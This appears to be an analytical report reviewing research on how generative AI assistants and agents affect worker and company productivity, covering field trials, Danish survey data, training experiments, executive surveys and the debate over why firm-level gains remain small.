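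Ni and colleagues sorted Alibaba's agents into fifths by their earlier ratings. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the bottom fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28, and the top fifth's customers came back slightly more often. The strongest agents spent 27% more time away from a conversation when they used the assistant, mostly in other customers' chats, and replied more slowly when they returned. The researchers think the tool disrupted a routine that had worked. These results need careful reading because the "top" agents had typically been in the job for only about four months. The simple average of the effects on the five groups is also roughly 0.16 points, four times the effect on all agents, so the bottom fifth probably handled few of the rated chats, and its large gain probably mattered less to Alibaba than it appears to.

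Other studies point the other way. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 developers in which experienced developers got most of the gains, and a field experiment in Kenya in which an AI adviser helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were not. At Microsoft, junior engineers and senior managers both gained more than those at levels in between, though recent hires' gains may partly reflect learning the job.

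The findings conflict less when the type of task is considered. Suppose a beginner handles 60% of cases correctly, an expert handles 90%, and an assistant's suggestions are right 80% of the time. A beginner who accepts every suggestion improves from 60% to 80%. An expert who does the same drops from 90% to 80%, and one who checks each suggestion stays at 90% but loses time. On an unfamiliar problem, where the assistant is right only 40% of the time, the beginner drops from 60% to 40%, while the expert notices the mistakes. Customer service scripts resemble the first case, and advice on how to save a struggling business resembles the second. A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that beginners tend to gain most on simple tasks, while results for complex tasks are mixed. Over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks.

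AI agents may favour experts more than AI assistants do, because the person's work shifts to dividing up a job and judging the result. A developer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that juniors "don't know what they don't know". But a strong enough model also does some of the judging, so beginners may need less skill to get a good result.

Cruces and colleagues tested whether beginners learn anything from using AI or only pass on its work. Their experiment took place outside companies, with 1,174 Argentine adults who had to solve a business problem, some of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant closed three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education. When the researchers took it away, the people who had used it did no worse than those who never had it. Heavy users did clearly better afterwards only if they had also worked hard on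 the problem themselves.

### Old models and new agents

Most of these results come from models that are now several generations old.

| Study | Tool and model | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Assistant on an early GPT | Gradual rollout, 5,172 agents | 15% more issues resolved an hour |
| Cui and co-authors | GitHub Copilot, before GPT-4 | Three randomised trials, 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks |
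| Dillon and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot, GPT-4 | Randomised, 7,137 workers, six months | 1.3 hours less email a week |
| Ni and colleagues | Assistant on Qwen, early 2024 | Randomised, 5,940 agents, four weeks | Chats 1.1% shorter |
| Wang and colleagues | Alibaba's agent, mid-2024 | Randomised, 647 workers, 17 days | Chats 3.2% shorter |
| METR, first study | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Randomised tasks, 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer |
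| METR, second study | Agents and other tools of late 2025 | Randomised tasks, 57 developers | Tasks 4% to 18% shorter, uncertain |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, early 2026 | Comparison with non-users, four months | 24% more merged pull requests |

Of these findings, the sizes of the gains on single tasks are the least likely to hold. Demirer and colleagues found that each generation of coding tools added to the effect of the one before, and METR believes that AI went from slowing its developers down to speeding them up within a year. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence of how a coding agent affects an engineer's work now. In customer service, Alibaba's 2024 agent needed human help in 65% of its chats, whereas Pearson says its agents now handle 63% of its cases. The two companies' cases may differ in difficulty, but a newer model would almost certainly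 need less human help with Alibaba's chats.

Results that depend on how a company is organised should last longer. A better model will not reduce repeat contacts if it follows the same refund rules, and more code will not lead to many more releases while people review all of it. Companies can loosen those limits by letting AI agents issue refunds or approve code, but they then take on the risk of the agents' mistakes. The wide variation between firms in the Copilot trial is also likely to persist, since every firm had the same product and some hardly used it.

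Whether beginners or experts will gain more is the hardest result to predict. In the example above, a model that is right 95% of the time helps both but still helps the beginner more. As companies hand routine cases to agents, however, employees keep the unusual ones, where even a good model fails more often and experience matters more. This happened to a mild degree in Alibaba's trial, where the agent handled standard requests and left the rest to people.

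No randomised trial in the table tests a 2026 agent, and METR's experience suggests that such trials will become harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI. A large company could instead randomly choose whole teams to get a new agent while the others keep their current assistant, so nobody would have to give up AI. Since colleagues would get the agent together, the company could also see whether meetings and handovers change. The Copilot trial could not show this because its users were too thinly spread.

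## What training and encouragement add to access

Dillon and colleagues found that some firms used the same Copilot licences far more than others, and they suspected that training or management explained the difference. Most of the evidence on this comes from comparing workplaces that chose different approaches. The largest comparison is Danish, and its researchers could compare what workers reported about AI with official pay records.

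### What happens where employers encourage AI

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard ran two surveys with Statistics Denmark. They picked 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers, and drew workplaces at random within each. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey in late 2024. They linked each person's answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

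Where employers encouraged chatbots, 83% of workers had used one for work and 21% used one daily, compared with 47% and 8% where employers did not. The gap between men's and women's use was also smaller with encouragement, 5 percentage points rather than 12.

Companies that encourage employees to use AI often also supply their own chatbot and a training course. In an update of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard estimate how many similar workers would use a chatbot under each measure.

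| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Supplied a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Gave training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Encouragement is the cheapest of the three measures and was associated with the largest rise in use. Users whose employers encouraged them also reported saving more time and doing better work. Training or a company chatbot without encouragement was associated with smaller reported benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard suspect that employers who train staff without encouraging them mainly want to prevent misuse. Trained workers were especially likely to report new tasks in ethics and compliance, which is consistent with that explanation.

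Firms did not adopt these measures at random, so keen staff may have pushed their employers into encouraging AI. Two findings make this less of a concern than usual. A firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, so otherwise similar firms differed in whether they encouraged AI. Encouragement also draws in reluctant people, who probably have less to gain. This should lower the average benefit per user, yet users in the 2025 analysis reported benefits 10% to 40% greater where employers encouraged them. But all of these benefits are self-reported, and workers whose bosses are enthusiastic about AI may feel some pressure to be enthusiastic too.

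### Time saved without a change in pay

Danish users reported saving 25 minutes on each day they used a chatbot, but the typical user turned to one only every third or fourth day. The average saving was 2.8% of working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. It ranged from 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbot use to 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks.

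Chatbots also created work. About 8% of users had entirely new tasks where the employer had taken none of the three steps, compared with roughly 17% where it had. Humlum and Vestergaard classify 35% of the new AI-related tasks as checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some teachers who had never used a chatbot also had more to do, with 10% reporting extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

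Pay did not change with chatbot use or encouragement. Users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used a chatbot nor been encouraged to, and other users earned 4% more, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out and did not widen afterwards. The 2025 analysis, with records to June 2024, ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%. The update, with records to December 2024, rules out effects larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among daily users, people who reported saving over an hour a day, or workplaces that took all three measures. Employment did not change at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

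The study does not measure output, so these results don't prove that chatbots had no effect on it. An employee who saves an hour and spends it on another task records the same hours as before. The researchers estimate that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reach their pay. If so, a 2.8% gain would raise pay by less than 0.2%, which is far too little to see in these records. Still, the pay figures show that employees had received almost none of the benefit two years after ChatGPT appeared, which may matter to a company asking them to be enthusiastic about chatbots.

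The only change in the records was in people's occupations. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have recently switched occupations, so by December 2024 they were working more hours in their latest occupation, by about 4% of a full-time job. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped them move into the new job, or people learning a new job may find chatbots more useful.

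### Trials inside companies

Gap Inc., an American clothing retailer, is one of the few companies that have tested AI training in a randomized trial. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, put 388 of its employees into pairs and randomly assigned each pair to a morning or afternoon session. Everyone had Copilot, so the trial compared ways of using it.

In the morning, pairs had 30 minutes to write a plan for using AI in their part of the business, working however they liked. Each person then took a standard course on Copilot's features and wrote a reply to three common worries about AI, such as job losses. In the afternoon, pairs had to discuss the plan on a video call and ask Copilot to write the first draft from the transcript. Their course taught them to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and to improve its answers over several rounds.

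The compulsory method for pairs went badly. An AI model graded the plans and gave the afternoon pairs 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the morning pairs. Only 71 of the 97 afternoon pairs produced a plan, compared with 93 in the morning, partly because some partners could not connect to each other. The grader tended to favor longer plans, and the morning plans were much longer, but a gap of 3.3 points remained after adjusting for length.

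The thought-partner course had no clear benefit. Afternoon participants averaged 18.1 out of 20 on the individual task and morning participants 17.3, a difference that chance could explain. Farach and colleagues then noticed that 68% of the replies had full marks, leaving little room for improvement, so they compared the share of perfect scores instead, which was 77% in the afternoon and 62% in the morning. But only 87 of the 194 afternoon participants handed in a reply, against 123 in the morning. Among everyone the lottery assigned, 35% of the afternoon group (67 people) and 39% of the morning group (76 people) wrote a perfect reply, so the afternoon group no longer had an advantage.

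The people who had just struggled through the afternoon's video calls may have failed to finish because they were tired or annoyed, not because of the course. The trial cannot separate the effect of the course from the effects of the time of day or the task before it. It also compared two kinds of training, so it cannot show whether either is better than no training. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge most of these problems.

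Other companies have started trials that encourage employees to use AI. Wu and Xu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Employee Performance*, registered one at a Chinese education company where about 500 sales counsellors all have a ChatGPT-based tool. A third of their teams, chosen by lottery, get demonstrations, reminders and advice, and the trial measures whether more parents buy the next set of lessons. The registry lists no results. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen) describes a trial at a large consulting firm that began in July 2026 and is due to end in July 2027. Half the employees get recognition and better promotion prospects for building AI agents from their own expertise.

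Encouragement can raise use without improving results. In *Guidance Over Adoption* (2026), a trial at a Chilean university, encouraging students to use a course assistant raised their reported use but not their midterm marks. At the Chinese medical device maker, which ordered employees to use AI, Gong and colleagues found that even those who had chosen to try the assistant padded their use to meet the quota.

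A more promising result comes from much smaller firms. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, researchers showed some of 515 fast-growing start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. The revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so the typical start-up gained less than the average. A founder can also reorganise a start-up in ways that a department head in a bank cannot. Still, the training covered where AI fits into a business, which prompting courses mostly leave out, and a large company could test something similar on its department heads.

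### Skill at questioning and checking

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) studied who benefits from AI when people must learn something quickly. They used 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly engineering undergraduates, as stand-ins for early-career workers. After a short test, the students spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. A lottery limited some to the free version of ChatGPT and let the others use anything except a language model. All then took a 28-question exam.

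The ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the others 48%. Students with high grades gained no more from ChatGPT than students with low ones, and prior knowledge of the subject made no significant difference. The gains were larger for students who were good at asking the model precise questions and at checking and refining its answers, a skill that Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence. Beginners gained the most, but only if they had this skill.

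Some of the beginners with ChatGPT also received a concept map listing the essential topics and a sensible order for studying them. They averaged 45%, against 38% for those without one, and their scores varied less (a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22). The map helped most among students who were worst at using AI. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. Because the groups were small, the map's benefit was not statistically significant.

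The experiment has two larger weaknesses. First, twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it, and the results cover only those who stayed. Second, the researchers describe their measure of the crucial skill inconsistently. They list it among the things students rated in themselves beforehand, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour. If it was a self-rating, it may partly measure experience or confidence. Anand and Idan recommend that companies give staff 60 to 90 minutes of training in prompting and checking, but they did not test such a course. The concept map was a guide to the subject, and a company's nearest equivalent would be a checklist for a particular job.

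An experiment at a technology consulting firm suggests something similar. Sun (2025), in *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity*, reports that the firm gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen employees (out of 250, according to Tulane University). Supervisors and outside judges rated those employees' work as more creative, and the gain was larger among people who plan and monitor their own thinking. These people already tended to ask whether an approach was working, which is much of what checking an AI's answer involves.

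Education may matter more than the Texas result suggests. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues found that people with more schooling used the assistant somewhat better, though those with less schooling gained more from it. Engineering students at one university have similar educations, as do most analysts at one bank. Within such a group, skill with AI could easily predict gains better than grades do, but across a whole workforce both AI skill and education may matter.

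### When a prompting lesson made answers worse

The best-known warning about training comes from a June 2023 experiment with 758 BCG consultants that used GPT-4, then the strongest model available. One group worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and a short lesson on writing prompts. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that on most tasks the lesson helped a little, raising quality scores from 5.68 to 5.86. But 373 of the consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

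| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rating for coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants who took the lesson were wrong most often, but they also finished fastest and wrote the most coherent answers. This could mislead a manager, who would see a well-argued document arrive early. The harm from using GPT-4 at all is clear in these figures, but the extra harm from the lesson is less certain. With about 120 people in each group, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points.

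A lesson like this could do harm by raising people's trust in AI answers more than their ability to judge them. People who learn to write better prompts get more polished answers, which look more reliable whether or not they are right. Suppose GPT-4 is right half the time on this problem, consultants working alone are right 84% of the time, and each consultant either accepts GPT-4's answer or works the problem out alone. The results would then fit if consultants without the lesson accepted GPT-4's answer 38% of the time and those with it accepted it 71% of the time.

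On another problem, where the model is right 95% of the time, consultants with the same habits would get 88% of answers right if untaught and 92% if taught. The lesson would then look like a success, although it had only taught the consultants to rely on the model more. They needed to learn when to rely on it, which takes practice on problems from their own work where the model fails.

A current model would probably solve the 2023 problem, and better models make blind trust less harmful on average. But they also make fewer errors, so people get less practice in spotting them. The trial at Gap cannot show whether people who take newer courses still trust the model blindly, because the grader scored documents for qualities such as completeness and insight, and neither task had a right answer that Copilot could miss.

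### Why companies' own figures mislead

Companies usually judge a course by comparing participants' results afterwards with those of people who didn't take it, or with their own results beforehand. Both comparisons tend to overstate the course's effect, because keen people sign up first and the tools improve during the measurement period.

Suppose the keenest agents in a customer service department each close 50 cases a week in January, and their colleagues each close 40. In March the department offers an AI course, and the keenest agents choose to take it. In April the supplier releases a better model to everyone, and by July the trained agents each close 60 cases a week and the others 44. Keen agents use the tool more, so the new model alone would have raised their output by 15%, to 57.5 cases.

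| Comparison | Cases a week | Apparent gain from the course |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents with untrained agents in July | 60 and 44 | 36% |
| Trained agents in July with the same agents in January | 60 and 50 | 20% |
| The same, after allowing for the 10% rise among colleagues | 60 and 55 | 9% |
| Trained agents with what they would have done untrained | 60 and 57.5 | 4% |

Only the last figure is the effect of the course, and the company cannot calculate it because it has no record of how the keen agents would have performed without training. Even the third comparison, which is more careful than most companies manage, produces an estimate more than twice the true gain.

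The Danish records show how a company could make this error. A company that compared its chatbot users with everyone else in 2024 might have found them earning 9% more and credited the chatbot, although they had earned more before it existed. Self-reports can add to the problem, because people who have just spent a day on a course would like to believe it helped.

### A staggered rollout by lottery

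A company can measure the effect of a course by randomly choosing which teams take it first. Suppose it has 300 office teams of 20 people and enough trainers for 100 teams a quarter. It randomly assigns 100 teams each to January, April and July. From January to March, it compares the first 100 teams with the 200 still waiting. From April to June, it compares the 200 trained teams with the last 100. Random assignment spreads keen teams about evenly across the three groups, and everybody gets any better model at the same time, so neither is likely to distort the comparisons.

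Every team eventually gets the course. Similarly, Alibaba gave its customer service agent to all workers the day after its trial ended, as Wang and colleagues describe. In the quota study by Gong and colleagues, choosing by lottery which branches switched first would have removed the doubt about whether the early ones were simply better run.

The company should assign training at random by team rather than by individual, because trained employees pass on tips to the people beside them. Wu and Xu do this with groups of about 12. Randomizing by team makes the estimate less precise, since teammates' output tends to be similar. If individual output typically varies by 30% around the average and the correlation between teammates is 0.05, the first quarter's comparison could reliably detect a gain of about 3%. A trial with 500 people in 40 teams could reliably detect only gains of about 10% or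 more, so a small trial that finds no effect is weak evidence that a course does nothing.

The company should count everybody in the teams it selected, including people who skipped the course or left early, or it will repeat the problem with the missing replies at Gap. It should measure output from existing records, such as cases closed and complaints. A separate test could give staff a mix of correct and incorrect AI answers and score them on accepting the correct ones and rejecting the rest. If trained staff accept more of both, the course has taught them to trust AI but not to judge its answers. The test has to be hard enough that most people don't get full marks.

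The company could use a second lottery to settle what the Danish surveys leave open. Within each wave, it would randomly choose half the teams and ask their managers to encourage AI use, set aside time for practice and show their own attempts. It could then compare teams that had training, encouragement, both or neither, as long as some teams were still waiting for training and some for encouragement. If encouragement does as much as it seems to in Denmark, the company could spend much less on courses.

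The trial has no comparison group after July, so it cannot show whether the gains last a year or whether people lose skills they no longer practise. Keeping some teams waiting longer would help, but would mean withholding a course that may work.

Whether a trial is worth running depends on the length of the course. A two-hour course takes about 0.1% of a 1,700-hour working year, so it makes up for the staff's time within a year if it raises output by 0.1%, a gain too small for any company to detect. A company might as well give everyone the short course and check only that it doesn't teach people to trust wrong answers. A week-long course takes about 2% of the year, so a trial that assigns places by lottery is worth running before committing 6,000 people to it.

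## Whether the gains show up in company results

A randomized trial can show whether a department closes more cases after a training course, but it rarely shows whether the whole company sells more or spends less, which is what its directors want to know. Researchers often estimate a company's output per hour worked from its sales per employee, because most companies record sales and headcount. AI has so far changed sales per employee very little at most firms.

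### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms' sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%, and 89% reported no effect. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected the most, at 2.3%.

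Both averages are rough, because the executives chose from five answers instead of giving a number. The researchers counted a "small" effect as 2.5% and a "large" one as 7.5%, so an executive whose firm had gained 0.5% had to choose between no effect and 2.5%. The sample also includes the 31% of firms that don't use AI. If all of those reported no effect, the average gain among firms that use AI was about 0.4%, and only about one in six of them noticed any change. Well over half of the forecast 1.4% gain comes from the 12% of executives who expected a large one.

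These executives have less reason than most to overstate AI's benefits. Central banks ran three of the four national panels, and a university ran the fourth. Members of the American and British panels receive no payment for answering. Research grants from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council and two American funders paid for the study.

A survey of finance chiefs gives a much higher figure. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on nearly 750 corporate executives, mostly from a panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The executives reported an average gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. The 2025 gain is six times the four-country figure in a third of the time, although one economist, Brent Meyer of the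 Atlanta Fed, worked on both studies. The four-country survey's fixed answers cap any firm's gain at 7.5%, which stops a few very optimistic executives from pulling up the average. AI spending plans in the finance chiefs' survey are certainly lopsided, with a median of $35,000 and an average of $8.3 million per firm for 2026.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any part of their organisation's operating profit. That 37% was unchanged from a year earlier, although the share of organisations spreading AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44%. McKinsey paid for the survey and sells advice on AI, so it had no reason to play down the profits.

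| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | Respondents | Effect reported so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Central banks, a university and research grants | Executives at nearly 6,000 firms | Sales per employee up 0.29% in three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks | Nearly 750 executives | Labour productivity up 1.8% in 2025 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | McKinsey | 1,719 people at all levels | 37% see some effect on profit |

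### What company accounts show

Company accounts don't depend on what executives believe, but they don't record sales from AI separately, so researchers compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Among the recent studies listed in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), the highest estimate of the effect of adopting AI is about 4% more output per worker, mainly in large firms. It comes from a study that matched the European Investment Bank's survey of firms in the EU and the United States to their accounts for 2019 to 2024.

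The gain came through "capital deepening", meaning that firms gave each worker more equipment and software. The cost of these has to be subtracted from the gain. At a firm that produces $200,000 per worker a year, a 4% gain is worth $8,000 per worker, so if the extra equipment and software cost $5,000 a year, the firm keeps $3,000. Four of the six years came before chat assistants spread, so much of this AI was of the older kind.

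A bigger doubt comes from France, where firms that use AI are more productive largely because productive firms are the ones that adopt it, according to a study by Calvino and Fontanelli cited in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). In the four-country survey, larger, better-paying and more productive firms were also more likely to use AI.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no consistent link between deeper AI adoption and revenue per employee from 2016 to 2025 among the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index. The gains may not have arrived yet. Alternatively, less productive companies outside technology may have found AI more attractive, which would hide a real gain.

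Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (quoted in Peck, 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). His evidence is that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. This is weak support for "zero", because nobody knows how those measures would have changed without AI, and a gain of 0.3% over three years would be too small to see on a chart of them.

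### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

In July 2025 Project NANDA, a group at MIT's Media Lab that works on networks of AI agents, published *The GenAI Divide*, the source of the most quoted figure on this subject. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) gives the original wording: "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". The article also reports that 95% of organisations see no return, which is a different claim. A company with ten pilots and one success has a return even though nine pilots failed, and a pilot that saves $500,000 a year isn't extracting millions but hardly counts as a failure.

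The 5% seems to come from a chart of tools built for a particular task, which leaves out general assistants such as ChatGPT. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) points out that the 5% of organisations with such a tool in daily use should be compared with the 20% that had piloted one. On those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool daily, and most of the 95% without one in daily use had never run a pilot.

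Other numbers in the report are hard to reconcile with its headline. According to BigDATAwire, companies deployed 67% of the tools they developed with outside partners and 33% of those they built alone, so the overall deployment rate was between a third and two-thirds. BigDATAwire also objects that the report counts a pilot as a failure if it produced no sustained profit gains, even if it had some benefit. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

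By then investors had already reacted. Fortune (2025) reported that traders took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole. The report supports only the narrower claim that few organisations had moved a specialised AI tool from a test into daily work by early 2025.

### How gains disappear between the worker and the firm

Employees report savings from AI that don't appear in their companies' accounts. Both the reports and the accounts can be right, because several things have to happen before a saving affects a company's results.

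**Few people use the tools regularly.** *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half of American workers use generative AI, even where colleagues doing very similar work do. In the Copilot trial at 66 firms, about 37% of licence holders used it in a typical week. A 4% saving for 37% of staff averages out to about 1.5% across the company.

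**Saved time doesn't necessarily raise profits.** Danish chatbot users saved about an hour a week and mostly spent it on other tasks. At that rate, 37 people together save the hours of one full-time job, but in pieces of a few minutes that managers can't combine. To profit from the saved time, the company has to sell more or pay for fewer hours. A claims department can't settle more claims than customers submit, so it would have to cut jobs by not replacing people who resign, which takes years. According to Yotzov and colleagues, British executives who expect AI to cut jobs at their firms think about two-thirds of the reduction will come from hiring fewer people.

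Layoffs are quicker, but they may reduce the company's gain. Mark Ma and his colleagues compared the accounts of American public companies with millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that firms whose employees feel better about AI are more productive, and that share prices barely moved, on average, when companies announced AI layoffs. He concludes that fear for jobs cancels the gains. Employees at thriving firms may also feel better about AI because they have less to fear. Still, an employee who thinks saving time will lead to a colleague's layoff has a good reason not to mention the time saved.

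**Other steps in the process hold up the work.** Extra code still has to wait for people to review and release it, and office work can be delayed in the same way. A bank might need ten working days to approve a loan, one for drafting the paperwork and nine for waiting on documents, a valuation and a committee. An assistant that halves the drafting time would reduce the total to nine and a half days.

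The same thing has happened at Anthropic, which has rebuilt much of its work around its own models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff write more code, close more sales and process more contracts per person than before. But by August, employees' agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic sells these agents, so its output figures should be treated with some caution. Its account of the reading bottleneck is easier to believe because it doesn't help sales.

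Some delays are deliberate. Rob Hornby of the consultancy AlixPartners told Peck that banks have stopped projects because they might have to pay when an AI agent buys something a customer didn't want.

**Colleagues have to redo bad AI output.** BetterUp, a coaching company, and a Stanford University laboratory use the word "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but lacks substance. In their September 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers, 40% said they had received some in the previous month (BetterUp, *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*). Just under half of it passed between colleagues of the same rank, and 16% came from managers or people above them (Fortune, 2025).

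BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, since applying it to all 10,000 would give $22 million. Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $75 a month, or $900 a year.

Most of that is work shifted from one employee to another. According to BetterUp, recipients spent an average of 1 hour 51 minutes on each item, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the job properly. A sender can therefore accurately report saving an hour and a half on a task that took the company 20 minutes longer overall. The estimates rely on what annoyed recipients remembered, and BetterUp sells coaching that might help, but this shifting of work explains how a survey of users can find large time savings at a company that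 has none.

### An invented company

The figures in this example are invented, and they show how quickly the steps add up. Every employee costs the company $100,000 a year.

| Step | Share of all paid hours | Worth per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of staff save 4% of their hours | 2.4% | $2,400 |
| Half of the saved time becomes output | 1.2% | $1,200 |
| Rework takes some of it back | −0.4% | −$400 |
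| Left for the company | 0.8% | $800 |

If a company gets $800 a year in benefit per employee and buys everyone a $360 seat, it comes out $440 ahead on each. If the same benefit required $1,200 of metered agent use, the company would lose $400. Agents should save more time than an assistant, and users would have to save about 5.3% of their hours, instead of 4%, to cover the cost of the agents.

The company could also keep the same technology and turn three-quarters of the saved time into new output instead of half. That would bring in $1,400 per employee, enough to pay for the agents. Rework matters as much. If half the saved time went into new output but rework cost $900 a year, BetterUp's figure, instead of $400, only $300 would remain, less than the price of the seat.

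The table values an hour at what the company pays for it. An extra hour is worth more than that if it goes into something customers want, and nothing if it goes into work that nobody uses. The table also leaves out the cost of training and of testing the tools.

A gain of 0.8% is hard to detect in a company whose sales per employee rise or fall by several per cent a year for other reasons, so its chief executive could truthfully tell a survey that AI had made no difference. AI spending is easier to see, and BCG reports that companies plan to double it in 2026, to about 1.7% of revenue. At a firm that spends 30% of its revenue on staff, a 0.8% gain in their output is worth only about 0.24% of revenue, so spending 1.7% on AI has to pay off in some other way, such as through new products or a different way of working.

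### Redesigning the work

Redesign at the bank with the ten-day loan would mean reducing the nine days of waiting. Software could check each application as it arrives and ask for missing documents the same afternoon, and loans below a certain size could skip the committee. The customer might then have an answer in four days, even though drafting is no faster than before.

McKinsey's survey is usually cited as evidence that this improves company results. In it, Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as respondents who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of these respondents say their organisations have fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others.

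However, only 92 of the 1,521 respondents were high performers. Of the roughly 425 respondents whose organisations had redesigned their work, about 16% were high performers, compared with about 2% of the rest. Most organisations that redesigned their work therefore still didn't reach the top group. The share of high performers that had redesigned their work rose from 55% to nearly 75% in a year, but high performers remained 6% of the sample.

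Good management could explain the link between redesigning work and profit. Well-run firms would probably earn more from AI and be quicker to reorganise, even if reorganising did not raise profit. McKinsey's high performers are also twice as likely to have leaders who visibly back AI projects and a set way of measuring the results, and they spend more on the technology. Each respondent reported both the redesign and the profit, and one who led the redesign has a motive to see a profit.

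The experiment with 515 start-ups described in the previous section provides better evidence. All of them went through the same three-month accelerator and received its standard training, according to Infinity Compliance's *Startups that solved AI mapping problem generated 1.9x higher revenue, study finds*. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that the half of the start-ups that also saw other firms' methods found additional uses mostly in product development and strategy. If both halves started out alike, good management can't explain why these start-ups did better. The French exception points the same way. Firms that develop their own AI seem to gain from it, and they are probably the ones that change their processes most, though they also employ the best engineers.

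Redesign probably brings larger returns, but nobody knows how much larger at big companies, and many of the people recommending it sell it as a service. Hornby, whose firm advises on such projects, told Peck that nearly every company needs a substantial transformation and called this "a massive creator of demand".

### Whether the gains are only late

Optimists expect the gains to arrive after a delay, because companies pay for a new technology before they learn to use it. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern, which economists call a J-curve, in Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted industrial AI at first became less productive and less profitable and held more half-finished goods, but did better later. Older businesses lost the most. A chat assistant disrupts an office much less than new machinery disrupts a factory, so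 the early losses should be smaller, and the later gains may be smaller too.

The gains from electricity and computers both came late. Factories gained little from electricity while they used one big motor to replace the steam engine. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, which took decades. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains showed up in the 1990s. But both technologies succeeded, and one that never raises productivity looks the same in its early years.

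American productivity has been rising quickly. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year before. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947.

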